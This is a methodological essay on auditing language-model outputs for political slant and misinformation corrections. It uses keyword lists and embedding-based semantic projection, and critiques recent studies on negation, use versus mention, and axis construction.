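The auditor can record whether a list matches at all, how many times it matches, or how many times it matches per thousand words. These give different answers. Suppose two chatbot answers about an election contain alarming words:

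| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 100 | 600 |
| Matches | 2 | 6 |
| Any match? | Yes | Yes |
| Matches per 1,000 words | 20 | 10 |

Answers A and B tie on presence, but B scores higher on frequency and A on rate. Presence is suitable for detecting a correction, since one clear "false" is enough, while a rate is suitable for tone, which builds up over a text.

The count should also cover only the model's own words. Chatbots often restate the question, and a leading question full of alarming words will then raise the score of an answer that rejects it.

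### Checking that the list matches often enough

*Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020) advises researchers to check how frequent their candidate words are before using them. Görge and colleagues deleted every word that never occurred in their reference texts. They also added words one at a time, starting with the most frequent, and found that their gender score for a dataset of 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) barely changed after about 30 words. Labels on individual texts are more sensitive to gaps in the list, because one missing word can change the label of any text that depends on it.

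*Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, 2026) uses 219 terms to find mentions of 12 social and political groups in 902,111 French news headlines. Sobhy decided in advance to include a group only if a pilot run found at least 1,000 headlines that mentioned it. The final list matched 134,046 headlines, or 14.9 percent.

Few audits have that much text. If a list matches 4 outputs in 1,000, sampling error alone means the underlying match rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1 percent, so a doubling between two models may be due to chance. A word that matches everything is also uninformative. For example, "Trump" appears in most headlines about a Trump speech, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

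### Six headlines

A small set of rules for the Springfield rumour shows how keyword matching behaves. The rules run in order:

1. The headline mentions the claim if it contains a word starting with "eat" and also "pet", "dog" or "cat", singular or plural. If it doesn't, label it "claim not mentioned" and stop.
2. Label it an explicit correction if it contains a word starting with "fals" or "debunk", or "untrue", or the phrase "not true".
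3. Otherwise, label it an implicit correction if it contains "baseless", "unfounded", "no evidence", or a form of "deny" or "dismiss".
4. In rules 2 and 3, ignore a match if "not", "no" or "never" is among the three words before it. "Not true" and "no evidence" count as whole units.
5. Label everything else "no correction".

Here are the results on six invented headlines, next to the label that a careful reader would probably give:

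| Headline | Rules | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trump falsely tells debate audience that Haitians are eating cats | Explicit | Explicit |
| City officials find no evidence that migrants are eating cats | Implicit | Implicit |
| Migrants eating pets "not a false story", senator insists | None | None |
| Trump stands by pet-eating story and accuses press of falsehoods | Explicit | None |
| Nobody in Springfield is eating cats, police say | None | Implicit |
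| Not only false but cruel, pastor says of pet-eating rumour | None | Explicit |

The rules classify three headlines correctly. The negation rule helps with the senator's headline, where "false" on its own would have counted as a correction. But it misreads the pastor's, because "not only false" doesn't deny that the claim is false. In the headline about the press, the rules match a listed word that describes something other than the claim. The police headline plainly corrects the claim but uses no word on the list, so the rules miss it.

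Adding "nobody" to the list would fix the police headline, but the list would then classify "Nobody is stopping migrants from eating pets, caller tells mayor" as a correction. Every such addition requires rechecking texts that the list already handled correctly.

The totals can hide these disagreements. Without the pastor's headline, the rules and the reader would each mark two of five headlines as uncorrected, a rate of 40 percent, but would not mark the same two.

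These rules do much better on the 14 original news headlines in the study by Raman and colleagues, clearly misclassifying only one. The Haitian Times called Trump's claims racist without mentioning pets or eating, so the rules file its headline under "claim not mentioned". This is a poor test, though, because the rules' vocabulary came from the same story, and the list would probably fail on a different rumour.

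### Misreading negation

Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, counted words in interviews with four public commentators and collected examples of text the method misread. In one, the investor Ray Dalio said that he could be fairly confident of some things but "never absolutely totally confident". His statement expressed doubt, but it scored three points for certainty because the certainty list included "never", "absolutely" and "certain" (which he had used earlier in the sentence).

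Chen's program applied its negation rule only to positive and negative words, such as "stable" and "crisis", and its certainty list counted "never" as a sign of confidence. Taking "never" off the list and extending the rule to certainty words would have cancelled "absolutely". Chen considers the misreading a fundamental limitation of counting words that adding words to the lists can't fix, but that goes too far for this example.

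A three-word window misses other negations. In "I do not think that anyone has ever shown the story to be false", the "not" falls well outside the window before "false". "The mayor refused to call the story false" contains no negation word. A list could include phrases such as "refused to call" and "declined to describe", but there are too many to list them all.

### Words with several senses

In another sentence, Dalio says that a person has "a certain body" and can perhaps become more muscular "to a certain degree". "Certain" here means "particular", but Chen's program counted both uses as signs of confidence. The sentence also contains "maybe" twice. Chen writes that the word list does not account for this, although "maybe" is on the paper's own hedging list. Subtracting hedging words from certainty words would have given a score of zero, which is more reasonable.

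Many political words have more than one meaning. "Race" can mean an election or an ethnicity, so a word list for identity references that includes it would also match headlines about a governor's race. "Right" can mean a political side, a legal claim or "correct". "Party" and "alien" are also ambiguous.

Auditors commonly exclude phrases such as "governor's race", use software that labels each word's grammatical role, or drop the ambiguous word. Dropping the word is simplest but lowers recall, which an auditor may well accept if the word produces more false matches than correct ones. Grammatical labels would not help with "race", which is a noun in both senses.

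### Softening words

Dalio called his measures "sort of clear", and Chen's list counted "clear" as a sign of certainty, even though "sort of" weakens it. The same problem arises when a word list is used to find corrections. "Partly false" and "arguably false" both match "false", but the first means that only part of a claim is false, and the second means that a case can be made that it is false.

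A program can give a match half a point when "sort of", "partly" or "almost" comes just before it. This works for softeners next to the word they weaken, but not for "I think", which can weaken a whole sentence, including a match forty words later.

Sometimes the right label is also unclear. Dalio said that almost whoever wins the technology war "will win almost everything". The language model that Chen used as a comparison labelled the sentence as hedged, but many people would hear a bold prediction with two small qualifications. Before writing a rule for softeners, the auditor needs a codebook entry defining how much softening is enough to change the label.

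### Quotation and rebuttal

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. A person who says "migrants are eating pets" uses those words to make a claim, while a person who says "the story that migrants are eating pets is a hoax" only mentions them. A word list that flags the phrase "migrants are eating pets" will flag both sentences.

Word counts can easily mislead in audits of misinformation, because a good correction usually repeats the claim. If an auditor counts how often each model writes "eating pets", the model that rebuts the rumour most specifically could get the worst score.

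More capable classifiers also struggled with the distinction. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, paired harmful statements with rebuttals that people had written to them. They first asked models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language, and then whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation. These are the results for GPT-4, the best of the models they tested:

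| | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions that GPT-4 mistook for use | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Rebuttals that GPT-4 labelled harmful | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| The same, after a prompt explained the distinction | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Harmful statements caught before the new prompt | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Harmful statements caught after it | 77.6% | 89.6% |

GPT-4 labelled 15.8 percent of rebuttals harmful when it had mistaken mention for use, and 4.5 percent when it had not. A confusing text could cause both mistakes, so this difference doesn't prove that one caused the other. Better evidence comes from a prompt that gave the model a definition, examples and an instruction to reason step by step. With this prompt, false alarms fell sharply and the model still caught nearly as many harmful statements.

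The error rate also varied with the group being defended. GPT-4 wrongly labelled as hate speech 12.2 percent of rebuttals that defended Jews, compared with 0.8 percent of those that defended migrants. It mistook 25 percent of misinformation rebuttals with quotation marks for misinformation, compared with 10 percent of those without, perhaps because people quote the most severe language word for word.

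An auditor who deletes everything inside quotation marks before counting words from a list can remove the claim a headline is about. Fox's original headline in the Springfield set was about a focus group's reaction to Trump's claim about migrants "eating the dogs". Without the quoted words, the headline no longer mentions the claim. Deletion also misses the claims repeated in many informal rebuttals, because people often write these without quotation marks.

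Models much newer than GPT-4 now exist, and several tests from 2026 revisit the question. The cleanest, Yadav and Bhardwaj's *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), studies insults to women in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It uses pairs of sentences that share a slur but differ in what the speaker does with it, such as "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong". A model gets credit only if it labels both sentences in a pair correctly.

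Yadav and Bhardwaj's test has 144 sentences with slurs, half abusive and half condemning abuse, so the rule "if there is a slur, it is misogyny" is right exactly half the time. On these pairs, the best of five simple trained classifiers got 82 percent right. A leading language model made no mistakes, but it had prior exposure to the test's design, and Yadav and Bhardwaj call its score an optimistic ceiling. Their first example is debatable, since "She was called [slur]" could be a neutral report.

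The same paper shows how testing a word list on someone else's data can mislead. In an existing set of 500 comments, the slurs had been replaced with placeholder tags. A rule that checked only for a tag labeled every comment correctly without detecting misogyny.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that detection models still misclassified real tweets that quoted or mentioned hate. Their main problem, however, was giving high scores to profane or aggressive tweets that targeted no protected group. These made up 38 percent of the highest-scoring tweets on average. An auditor who only separates the use of hateful language from its mention may therefore leave a larger error in place.

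A speaker can also use a slur without contempt, as when members of the group it targets use it among themselves. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the moderation model LlamaGuard 3 flagged such reclaimed uses at high rates for two of three slurs, and it assigned reclaimed and derogatory uses to much the same categories of harm. A word list can't separate the two uses either, because they differ in who is speaking and to whom.

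Journalists quote other people's rhetoric, which also complicates the measurement of news text. One Le Parisien headline in Sobhy's data quotes a phrase about France being submerged by migrants and reports that the politician Yaël Braun-Pivet was uncomfortable with it. Three language models all labelled the headline as framing migrants as a threat, although the newspaper was reporting an objection to the threatening words. Sobhy acknowledges that a headline often doesn't contain enough context to tell whose words it presents. Auditors can still count such headlines if they label the result "contains threat wording" rather than "presents migrants as a threat".

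### Wording that the list lacks

Some harmful statements contain no suspicious word. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of automated moderators, includes the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." The language model OLMo-2-7B did not flag it. A list of slurs would also miss it, and adding "disabled" to the list would flag articles on disability policy.

Even simple references to a group are hard to list completely. Sobhy's terms had these scores for three of the 12 groups:

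| Group | Terms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants | 26 | 1.000 | 0.674 |
| Workers | 14 | 0.860 | 0.491 |
| Jews | 14 | 0.696 | 0.970 |

In this check, every headline the list matched for migrants was about migrants, but the list missed a third of the headlines about them. It missed half of those about workers. It caught nearly all the headlines about Jews, but about three in ten of its matches for that group were wrong. Raw match counts would therefore understate how often the press mentions migrants and overstate how often it mentions Jews. Sobhy acknowledges that the list misses paraphrases by design but rightly defends it as transparent and reproducible, and the table shows its errors.

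Word-list measures can also miss stereotypes when texts are split into sentences. Görge and colleagues give an example in which one sentence identifies a woman and the next says that "they" are bad drivers. A program that requires a group word and a stereotype in the same sentence will flag neither sentence, because the group word is in the first and the stereotype is in the second.

Words missing from the list cause particular trouble in audits that run for months. If a new version of a model writes "unsupported" where the old one wrote "baseless", an auditor using the rules above will wrongly conclude that the model has stopped correcting the rumour. The auditor should read a fresh sample after every model update, even if the list worked well before.

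### Chen's test of certainty

Chen's full study is the most ambitious recent argument against word lists and covers much more than individual misreadings. It uses 85 interviews with Dalio, the technology investor Cathie Wood, the economist Kenneth Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan. After a language model removed the interviewers' words, 32,625 sentences remained.

Chen counted negative words such as "crisis" and "debt", emphatic words such as "always" and "clearly", and hedging words such as "perhaps" and "might". The study gave each speaker a monthly score on each list and then calculated r, the correlation between two series of scores. The value of r runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two series rise and fall together.

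A language model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, then labelled every sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. Chen calculated the same correlations from the monthly percentages of sentences with each label.

| Speaker | Months | Word lists: negative and emphatic | Word lists: negative and hedged | Model: negative and emphatic | Model: negative and hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
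| Dalio | 21 | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.206 | 0.296 |
| Wood | 14 | 0.725 | 0.797 | −0.514 | 0.679 |
| Rogoff | 10 | 0.917 | 0.876 | 0.063 | 0.875 |
| Zeihan | 12 | 0.932 | 0.883 | −0.223 | 0.722 |

All four speakers sound more certain when they are more negative according to the word counts, but the model's labels show no statistically significant link of that kind for any of them. According to the labels, three of the four hedge more in their negative months. Chen got similar results from two established word lists for certainty, with correlations between 0.628 and 0.973.

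Chen argues that people use emphatic words when discussing serious subjects, whether or not they are sure. The paper supports this with 547 of Dalio's sentences that contain an emphatic word. The language model labelled 135 of them as hedged and 88 as neutral, a total of 223, or 41 percent. The examples from Dalio above are among these 223. Chen concludes that word counts can indicate the opposite of a speaker's real attitude.

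### The problem with the monthly scores

There is a simpler explanation for the high correlations, and it lies in the formula for the monthly scores. As printed, it is:

score = matches × 30,000 / average interview length

The matches are the total for the whole month, but the length is the average for one interview, in characters. Since the average is the month's total length divided by the number of interviews, the formula is the same as:

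score = 30,000 × (matches / total length) × number of interviews

The first two factors give a proper rate per 30,000 characters. The last one shouldn't be there. Suppose that a speaker talks in exactly the same way in every interview, and that each interview is 30,000 characters long:

| | Month with one interview | Month with five interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Negative words | 20 | 100 |
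| Emphatic words | 10 | 50 |
| Average interview length | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Negative score, as printed | 20 | 100 |
| Emphatic score, as printed | 10 | 50 |
| Negative words per 30,000 characters | 20 | 20 |
| Emphatic words per 30,000 characters | 10 | 10 |

Both scores are five times as high, although nothing about the speaker has changed. Over many months, both will rise and fall with the number of interviews, so they will move together. Any two word lists would show this, even lists of colours and vegetables, if the speaker used such words at a fairly steady rate.

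The effect can even reverse a relationship. In this invented example, the speaker uses fewer emphatic words whenever the talk gets more negative:

| Interviews in month | Negative rate | Emphatic rate | Negative score | Emphatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 22 | 9 | 110 | 45 |

The two rates have a correlation of exactly −1, while the two scores have a correlation of 0.98.

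Dalio gave his 35 interviews unevenly over 21 months, with five in January 2026. The formula would also explain why the pattern looks the same for four very different people, why it appears with other word lists, and why negative talk goes with both certainty and hedging, which are supposed to be opposites. Chen takes this uniformity as evidence about how language works.

The language model's scores are percentages of sentences, so they don't grow with the number of interviews. The drop from 0.851 to 0.206 for Dalio therefore reflects both a different way of reading sentences and a different way of adding them up. Separating the two effects would require recalculating the word scores as rates. Chen's program may also have computed something other than the printed formula. The code would show whether it did, and Chen promises to release it when a journal or conference accepts the paper.

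### What survives of the argument

The 223 sentences come from comparing labels one sentence at a time, so they do not depend on the formula. They show that the word list and the language model often disagree, but not how often the word list is wrong, since no human labelled any of the sentences. The prompt included instructions to be conservative and to prefer "neutral" when unsure, which may account for some of the 88 neutral labels. Chen also argues that these misreadings cluster in negative passages, as they would have to in order to create a false link with negativity, but reports no count.

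The claim that negative talk goes with hedging is weaker. To check that the results did not depend on one model, Chen had Doubao and GPT-5.4 label the same ten samples of 100 sentences. Within those samples, the average correlation between negativity and hedging was almost zero (0.007 for Doubao and 0.013 for GPT-5.4). Negative sentences were slightly more likely to be emphatic, with average correlations of 0.183 for Doubao and 0.124 for GPT-5.4.

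The two models agree, which Chen treats as a successful check, but the result they agree on doesn't reproduce the monthly pattern. The result and the pattern can both be true, since a month may contain many negative sentences and many other sentences that are hedged. In that case, the monthly figures don't show that these speakers hedge their negative statements.

The examples of misreading are sound, and a reader can confirm most of them without relying on a model. The list of failures is useful for checking other word lists. The disagreement on 41 percent of flagged sentences is also a good reason to have people check a count of emphatic words before reporting it as a measure of confidence. The larger claim, that word counts created a false link between pessimism and certainty because of how they score language, remains unproven.

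Two steps would test it with fairly little work. Chen could divide each month's matches by that month's total length and recalculate the correlations. Two people could then label a few hundred of the sentences, including some without emphatic words, without seeing how the word list or the language model had classified them.

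## Placing text on a left–right axis with embeddings

Word lists are poorly suited to measuring political lean because two headlines can share most of their words and still favour opposite sides. Many researchers instead use embeddings, in a method usually called semantic projection. They choose examples of left-leaning and right-leaning text, draw a line between the two groups in the embedding space, and check where each output falls along it.

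### How semantic projection works

1. Choose words or texts for the two poles.
2. Embed them and average the embeddings at each pole. This gives one list of numbers for the left (l) and one for the right (r).
3. Subtract l from r. The result is the axis, which points from left to right.
4. Embed each output x and calculate its position along the axis:

s(x) = x · (r − l) / ‖r − l‖

The numerator is a dot product, as in cosine similarity, and the denominator is the length of the axis. A higher score means the text is further right.

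Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding has only two numbers. The left-leaning texts have the embeddings (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the right-leaning texts have (4, 4) and (4, 6). The averages are l = (1, 1) and r = (4, 5). The axis is r − l = (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

| Text | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pole | (1, 1) | (3 + 4) / 5 | 1.4 |
| Right pole | (4, 5) | (12 + 20) / 5 | 6.4 |
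| Headline A | (2, 4) | (6 + 16) / 5 | 4.4 |
| Headline B | (6, 1) | (18 + 4) / 5 | 4.4 |

The centre of this scale is 3.9, not 0, because 3.9 is the score of the point halfway between the poles. Both headlines therefore fall slightly to the right of centre, though the centre is neutral only if the poles are equally extreme. Headlines A and B have the same score despite very different embeddings, because the score depends only on a text's position along the axis.

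*SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) turned this older idea into a general tool for scoring words, with 732 axes built from pairs of opposites such as "respectful" and "disrespectful". Its score is the cosine similarity between a word's embedding and the axis, so it also divides by the embedding's length. In the example above, that would give headline A 0.98 and headline B 0.72 instead of a tie. The two formulas give the same result for networks that make every embedding one unit long.

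One of their tests shows how easily such a score can mislead. They compared Reddit comments from supporters of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders in 2016, and "immigration" scored as more positive among Trump's supporters. When they read the comments, they found many people saying they agreed with or supported banning immigration.

### The headline study's axis

Raman and colleagues drew on SemAxis for their headline audit but built their poles from content labels instead of words or texts. Each headline had 14 labels, such as whether it mentions ethnicity or describes Trump's statement as false. They don't report which two of their 16 yes/no questions they left out. An open embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turned each headline into 768 numbers.

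The team then trained a small neural network to predict a headline's embedding from its labels. When many headlines share the same labels, the network's best prediction is the average of their embeddings. If no headline has a given combination of labels, the network extrapolates.

The team picked the labels most strongly associated with left-leaning coverage as the left pole. For the right pole, it picked the combination at the greatest Manhattan distance from the left one, which for yes/no labels is the number of labels that differ. The network converted both combinations into embeddings, and the team projected every headline onto the line between them.

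### What the right pole represents

No right-leaning text defined the right pole, and being different from the left doesn't make a headline right-wing. This invented left pole has five labels, and the other columns show how two headlines from the study would probably score on them:

| Label | Left pole | "Findlay works to embrace immigrant community…" | "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets" |
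|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the accusation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Describes Trump's statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Calls it false | Yes | No | No |
| Calls it racist | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetuates the claim | No | No | Yes |
| Labels that differ from the left pole | | 4 | 3 |

The headline about a town welcoming immigrants is farther from the left pole than the one repeating the rumour, so it would be the better candidate for the right pole. Searching every possible combination of labels, not just those found in real headlines, would be no better, because the farthest combination would reverse every label and describe a headline that perpetuates the accusation without mentioning it.

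The study's actual left pole may have avoided these problems, but the paper doesn't print either pole. The axis may therefore run from "condemns Trump's statement" to "is about something else". Such an axis could still correlate with partisanship in coverage of this story, but it would be a strange way to measure how right-leaning a text is.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) builds its axis in the internal states of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The axis separates the parties with an AUC of 0.945, so a randomly chosen Republican tweet would fall further towards the Republican end than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time. The right end has a clear meaning because the tweets include text from both sides. Politicians' tweets aren't news headlines, though, so the axis would need a fresh test before anyone used it on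 journalism.

### How often the slant changed

Raman and colleagues used these scores to find generated headlines that amplified or reversed the slant of the original. These are the percentages of headlines with a statistically significant change:

| Model | Amplified | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.02 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 3.54 | 0.11 |
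| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.76 | 0.15 |
| Overall | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The paper doesn't state which test or threshold was used to decide that a change was significant, and a looser threshold would have produced higher rates. Despite these low rates, the team rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, apparently because the models also named Haitians far more often than the original headlines did.

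The example of amplification is more problematic. Reuters wrote "At debate, Trump shares falsehoods about pet-eating, infanticide". The generated headline began "Trump Makes False Claims, Spreads Viral Misinformation" and added that moderators had fact-checked him. The study counts this fuller correction of a false claim as a risk to freedom of thought, even though it scores correction favorably under access to information.

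Corrections can't explain all the amplification, though. Claude explicitly corrected the claim most often and had the lowest amplification rate, while Gemini did so least often and had the highest. Some of Gemini's headlines may have moved further right because they left out a correction, but we can't check this because the study doesn't separate leftward from rightward amplification.

### Does the score match human judgment?

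The main evidence that the axis measures partisanship is a Spearman correlation of 0.759 with human ratings. A Spearman correlation compares rankings instead of raw values. The paper reports the same figure for the agreement between the two annotators. If both figures are correct, the axis scores match the human ratings as closely as the annotators' ratings match each other, which would be impressive given how uncertain the right pole is.

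The match could be a coincidence. Two correlations that could each fall anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80 will agree to three decimals about one time in a hundred. It could also be a copying error, in which case one of the two results is missing from the paper. Recalculating both correlations from the annotations could settle this.

The paper also doesn't describe a test on headlines that played no part in building the measure. The team trained the network on all the headlines and seems to have used its own annotations both to choose the left pole and to check the scores. Reusing data this way tends to overstate accuracy. The effect may be small, because the network learned to predict embeddings rather than ratings, but measuring it would require newly labelled headlines.

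Even a held-out correlation could hide the errors that matter most here. The audit depends on differences between headlines for the same article, while a correlation across all headlines can be high just because the scores tell the articles apart. In this invented example, rank 1 is the furthest left:

| Article | Headline | Human rank | Score rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 1 | 2 |
| A | Generated | 2 | 1 |
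| B | Original | 3 | 4 |
| B | Generated | 4 | 3 |
| C | Original | 5 | 6 |
| C | Generated | 6 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.83, yet the scores get the direction of the change wrong for every article. A better test would have people judge which of two headlines for the same article leans further left, then check how often the scores match their judgments.

Raman and colleagues did report separate figures for a simpler measure based on word features. It correlated with human ratings at 0.853 on original headlines but only 0.444 on generated ones. There were just 14 originals, so the true correlation for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95. The 0.444 is more relevant because the audit is about generated headlines. The projection scores needed the same breakdown.

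Independent human ratings can provide a much clearer test of whether an axis measures what it is meant to measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, built an axis from 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, then compared its scores with people's ratings of a separate list of words. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 across four language models. Language models split some words into pieces, and for Llama 3.1 the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.37 when the team used the first piece instead of the last.

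### What else moves the score

An axis includes every difference between its poles, including those that aren't political. Suppose, for simplicity, that the first number in the two-number example measures slant and the second measures how much a text is about immigration. The right pole is higher on both, so the axis gives slant a weight of 0.6 and immigration a weight of 0.8. Headline B is much further right than headline A, with a slant of 6 compared with 2, but both get the same score on the axis because A is more about immigration.

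Matching the poles on topic fixes this. With poles of (1, 3) and (4, 3), the axis is (3, 0), and A scores 2 and B scores 6. The poles also need to match on length, style and names. If the left pole consists of long sentences that mention Trump and the right pole of short sentences that mention migrants, those differences will affect the score.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, argue that researchers too often treat a distance between embeddings as a social concept without ruling out such influences. They reviewed 17 influential papers that propose computational measures of social concepts, and none fully ruled out these influences.

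Their demonstration is less convincing. They built a score for gratitude in short texts and found that length and style explained 2 percent of the score's variation, while topic explained 78 percent. But they measured topic from the words in each text, and grateful people tend to write "thanks", so much of that 78 percent may reflect gratitude itself. An auditor of political text would face the same difficulty, because "illegals" and "undocumented" indicate both a topic and a side.

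Raman and colleagues removed much of the effect of topic by comparing headlines for the same article, but they didn't remove the effect of names. If the word "Haitian" moves a headline along the axis, most of the generated headlines will shift in the same direction even if their slant hasn't changed, because they use the word and few of the originals did. The team acknowledges that its embedding model may represent a general topic such as immigration better than partisan differences over one event.

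### The choice of poles

An and colleagues tested 100 pairs of pole words for an axis from positive to negative. The pair "good" and "bad" had an AUC of 92.4 percent, while "happy" and "evil", which also looks like a reasonable pair, had 67.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Adding the ten nearest words to each pole raised the average from 78.2 to 80.6 percent and the worst result to just over 71 percent.

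*Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) points out that a word's nearest neighbours may include its opposite, because opposites appear in similar sentences. This expansion can therefore add words with the opposite meaning, so someone should read the expanded list before using it.

Political axes can even turn around. Parschan (2026), in *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, ran 17 methods for placing political text on a left–right scale. One of them, Latent Semantic Scaling, scores words by how close they are to two sets of seed words, much as semantic projection does. Parschan applied it to German party manifestos with five different seed lists:

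| Seed words | Position of the AfD, a far-right party |
|---|---|
| The German words for "left" and "right" | Far right |
| "Fightin' Words" list | Far left |
| List derived from the Wordfish method | Far right |
| Laver–Garry list | Nearly all parties close to the centre |
| Jiang and colleagues' list | Nearly all parties close to the centre |

Another setting changed along with some of the seed lists, so the seed words may not explain the whole difference. Still, an auditor with the wrong list could report a far-right manifesto as far left. The error might go unnoticed in an audit of a language model, where the correct answer is less obvious.

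*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) describes the usual choice of seed words as ad hoc and uses human ratings to improve the axis. An auditor who does this needs a second set of ratings to test the result.

### Negation

A correction may depend on a single word, and embeddings often handle such words badly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, started with pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program then negated one sentence in each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white", for example. Cao checked whether eight embedding models placed the sentence closer to its own negation or to the other sentence in the pair:

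| Human rating of the original pair | Closer to its own negation |
|---|---|
| Unrelated (0 to 0.2) | 99.27% |
| Roughly similar (0.6 to 0.8) | 51.57% |
| Nearly equivalent (0.8 to 1) | 22.75% |

The 99.27 percent is less alarming than it looks, because a sentence about a white horse does have more in common with "The horse is not white" than with a sentence about the stock market. Cao also collected no human ratings for the negated pairs, so the right similarity for them is unknown. The other two rows are more worrying. Models scored the negation as closer to the original than a roughly similar sentence about half the time, and closer than a near-paraphrase more than a fifth of the time.

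Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, found a similar problem in both older embedding models and large language models. Negating a sentence or replacing a word with its opposite changed the embeddings less than expected. They suggest that the models overlook a single changed word when the rest of the sentence stays the same.

"Trump claims migrants are eating pets" and "Trump falsely claims migrants are eating pets" also differ by one word. Their embeddings will probably be very similar, although Cao tested "not" and similar negations rather than "falsely". In one of Cao's examples, a model gave a sentence and its negation a similarity of 0.94. If the embeddings have length 1, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.94) ≈ 0.35 apart, so their scores on any axis can differ by at most 0.35. By comparison, the scores of two texts with a similarity of 0.4 can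 differ by up to 1.10.

However, the projection can still register "falsely" when the distance is small. If the axis points in the direction in which "falsely" moves a headline, the score will reflect the entire change. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that match text with images and found that adding "not" moved the text embeddings in a fairly consistent direction. The embeddings therefore contained information about negation, even though overall similarity reflected it poorly.

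Either result is a problem for the headline study. If the word "falsely" barely changes a headline's score, a headline that rejects the rumour will score much like one that repeats it. If the word changes the score a lot, and calling the claim false is one of the labels that define the left pole, an accurate correction will count as a move to the left.

Cao also tested all-mpnet-base-v2, the model used in the headline study. It picked a paraphrase over a negation 71.45 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. This was the lowest score of the ten models in that test. On a harder three-option test that combined negation with opposites, it scored 31.32 percent, slightly below the 33.33 percent expected from guessing.

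### Reweighting the embedding

Cao's remedy gives more weight to the positions in an embedding that respond to negation. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each position. Cao takes a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation, and calculates each position's contribution to the sentence's similarity with the paraphrase, minus its contribution to the similarity with the negation. A large positive difference means that the position helps to distinguish the paraphrase from the negation.

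Averaging these differences over many examples and dividing by the largest average gives a value v for each position. The weight for position k is:

wₖ = exp(a × vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a × vⱼ)

The setting a controls how uneven the weights are, and a = 0 makes them all equal. For an embedding with three positions, v = (0, 0.5, 1) and a = 2 give weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The method multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight before any comparison.

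These are the percentages of correct choices before and after reweighting. The weights for complex negation came from 200 training examples. Those results are averages over ten random splits of the data, so the starting figure differs slightly from the one above.

| | Simple negation: before | After | Complex negation: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight newer models | 77.25 | 81.93 | 59.22 | 73.74 |
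| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 71.45 | 74.18 | 32.10 | 45.22 |

The method takes little computation, and on the simple test it lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by only about one percentage point. But all-mpnet-base-v2 still got a quarter of the simple cases and more than half of the complex ones wrong. Switching models would help more. The best newer model, mxbai-embed-large-v1, chose correctly on 83.64 percent of the simple cases without reweighting.

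Retraining the embedding model is another option. Cao warns that this may harm its performance on other tasks. However, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that training on synthetic examples written by a language model gave large gains on negation and comparable performance on general benchmarks. Neither remedy has been shown to improve a left–right axis. An auditor who reweights should apply the same weights to the pole texts and the outputs, and test the new axis from scratch.

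### Checks an auditor can run

Editing a few dozen real headlines and scoring them again will reveal many of these problems:

| Edit | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "Springfield" with "Dayton" | Almost no change | A change as large as those the audit reports |
| Replace "Trump" with "Harris" in "Trump falsely claims" | A clear move to the right | The headline stays on the left |
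| Delete "falsely" | A change consistent with the codebook | No change, or enough to count as a change in slant |

Swapping the politicians' names is especially useful. Calling a Democrat a liar doesn't normally make a headline left-wing, so if "Harris falsely claims" scores as far left as "Trump falsely claims", the axis is measuring accusations of falsehood. Li and colleagues suggest replacing names with placeholders before embedding a text. This removes the influence of names, but in political headlines it also hides who is being criticized, which readers need to know to judge the slant.

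Li and colleagues also propose writing a neutral version of each text and subtracting its score from the original's. This should cancel much of the effect of topic and length. It works only if the new versions are neutral, so a person should check a sample of them, particularly if a language model wrote them.

An auditor can first score a few texts whose lean nobody disputes, which will catch an axis that points the wrong way. To test the poles, the auditor can ask several people to independently choose pole texts matched for topic and length, then recalculate every result with each set. If Gemini amplifies slant more than LLaMA with one set of poles and less with another, the results don't support ranking the two models.

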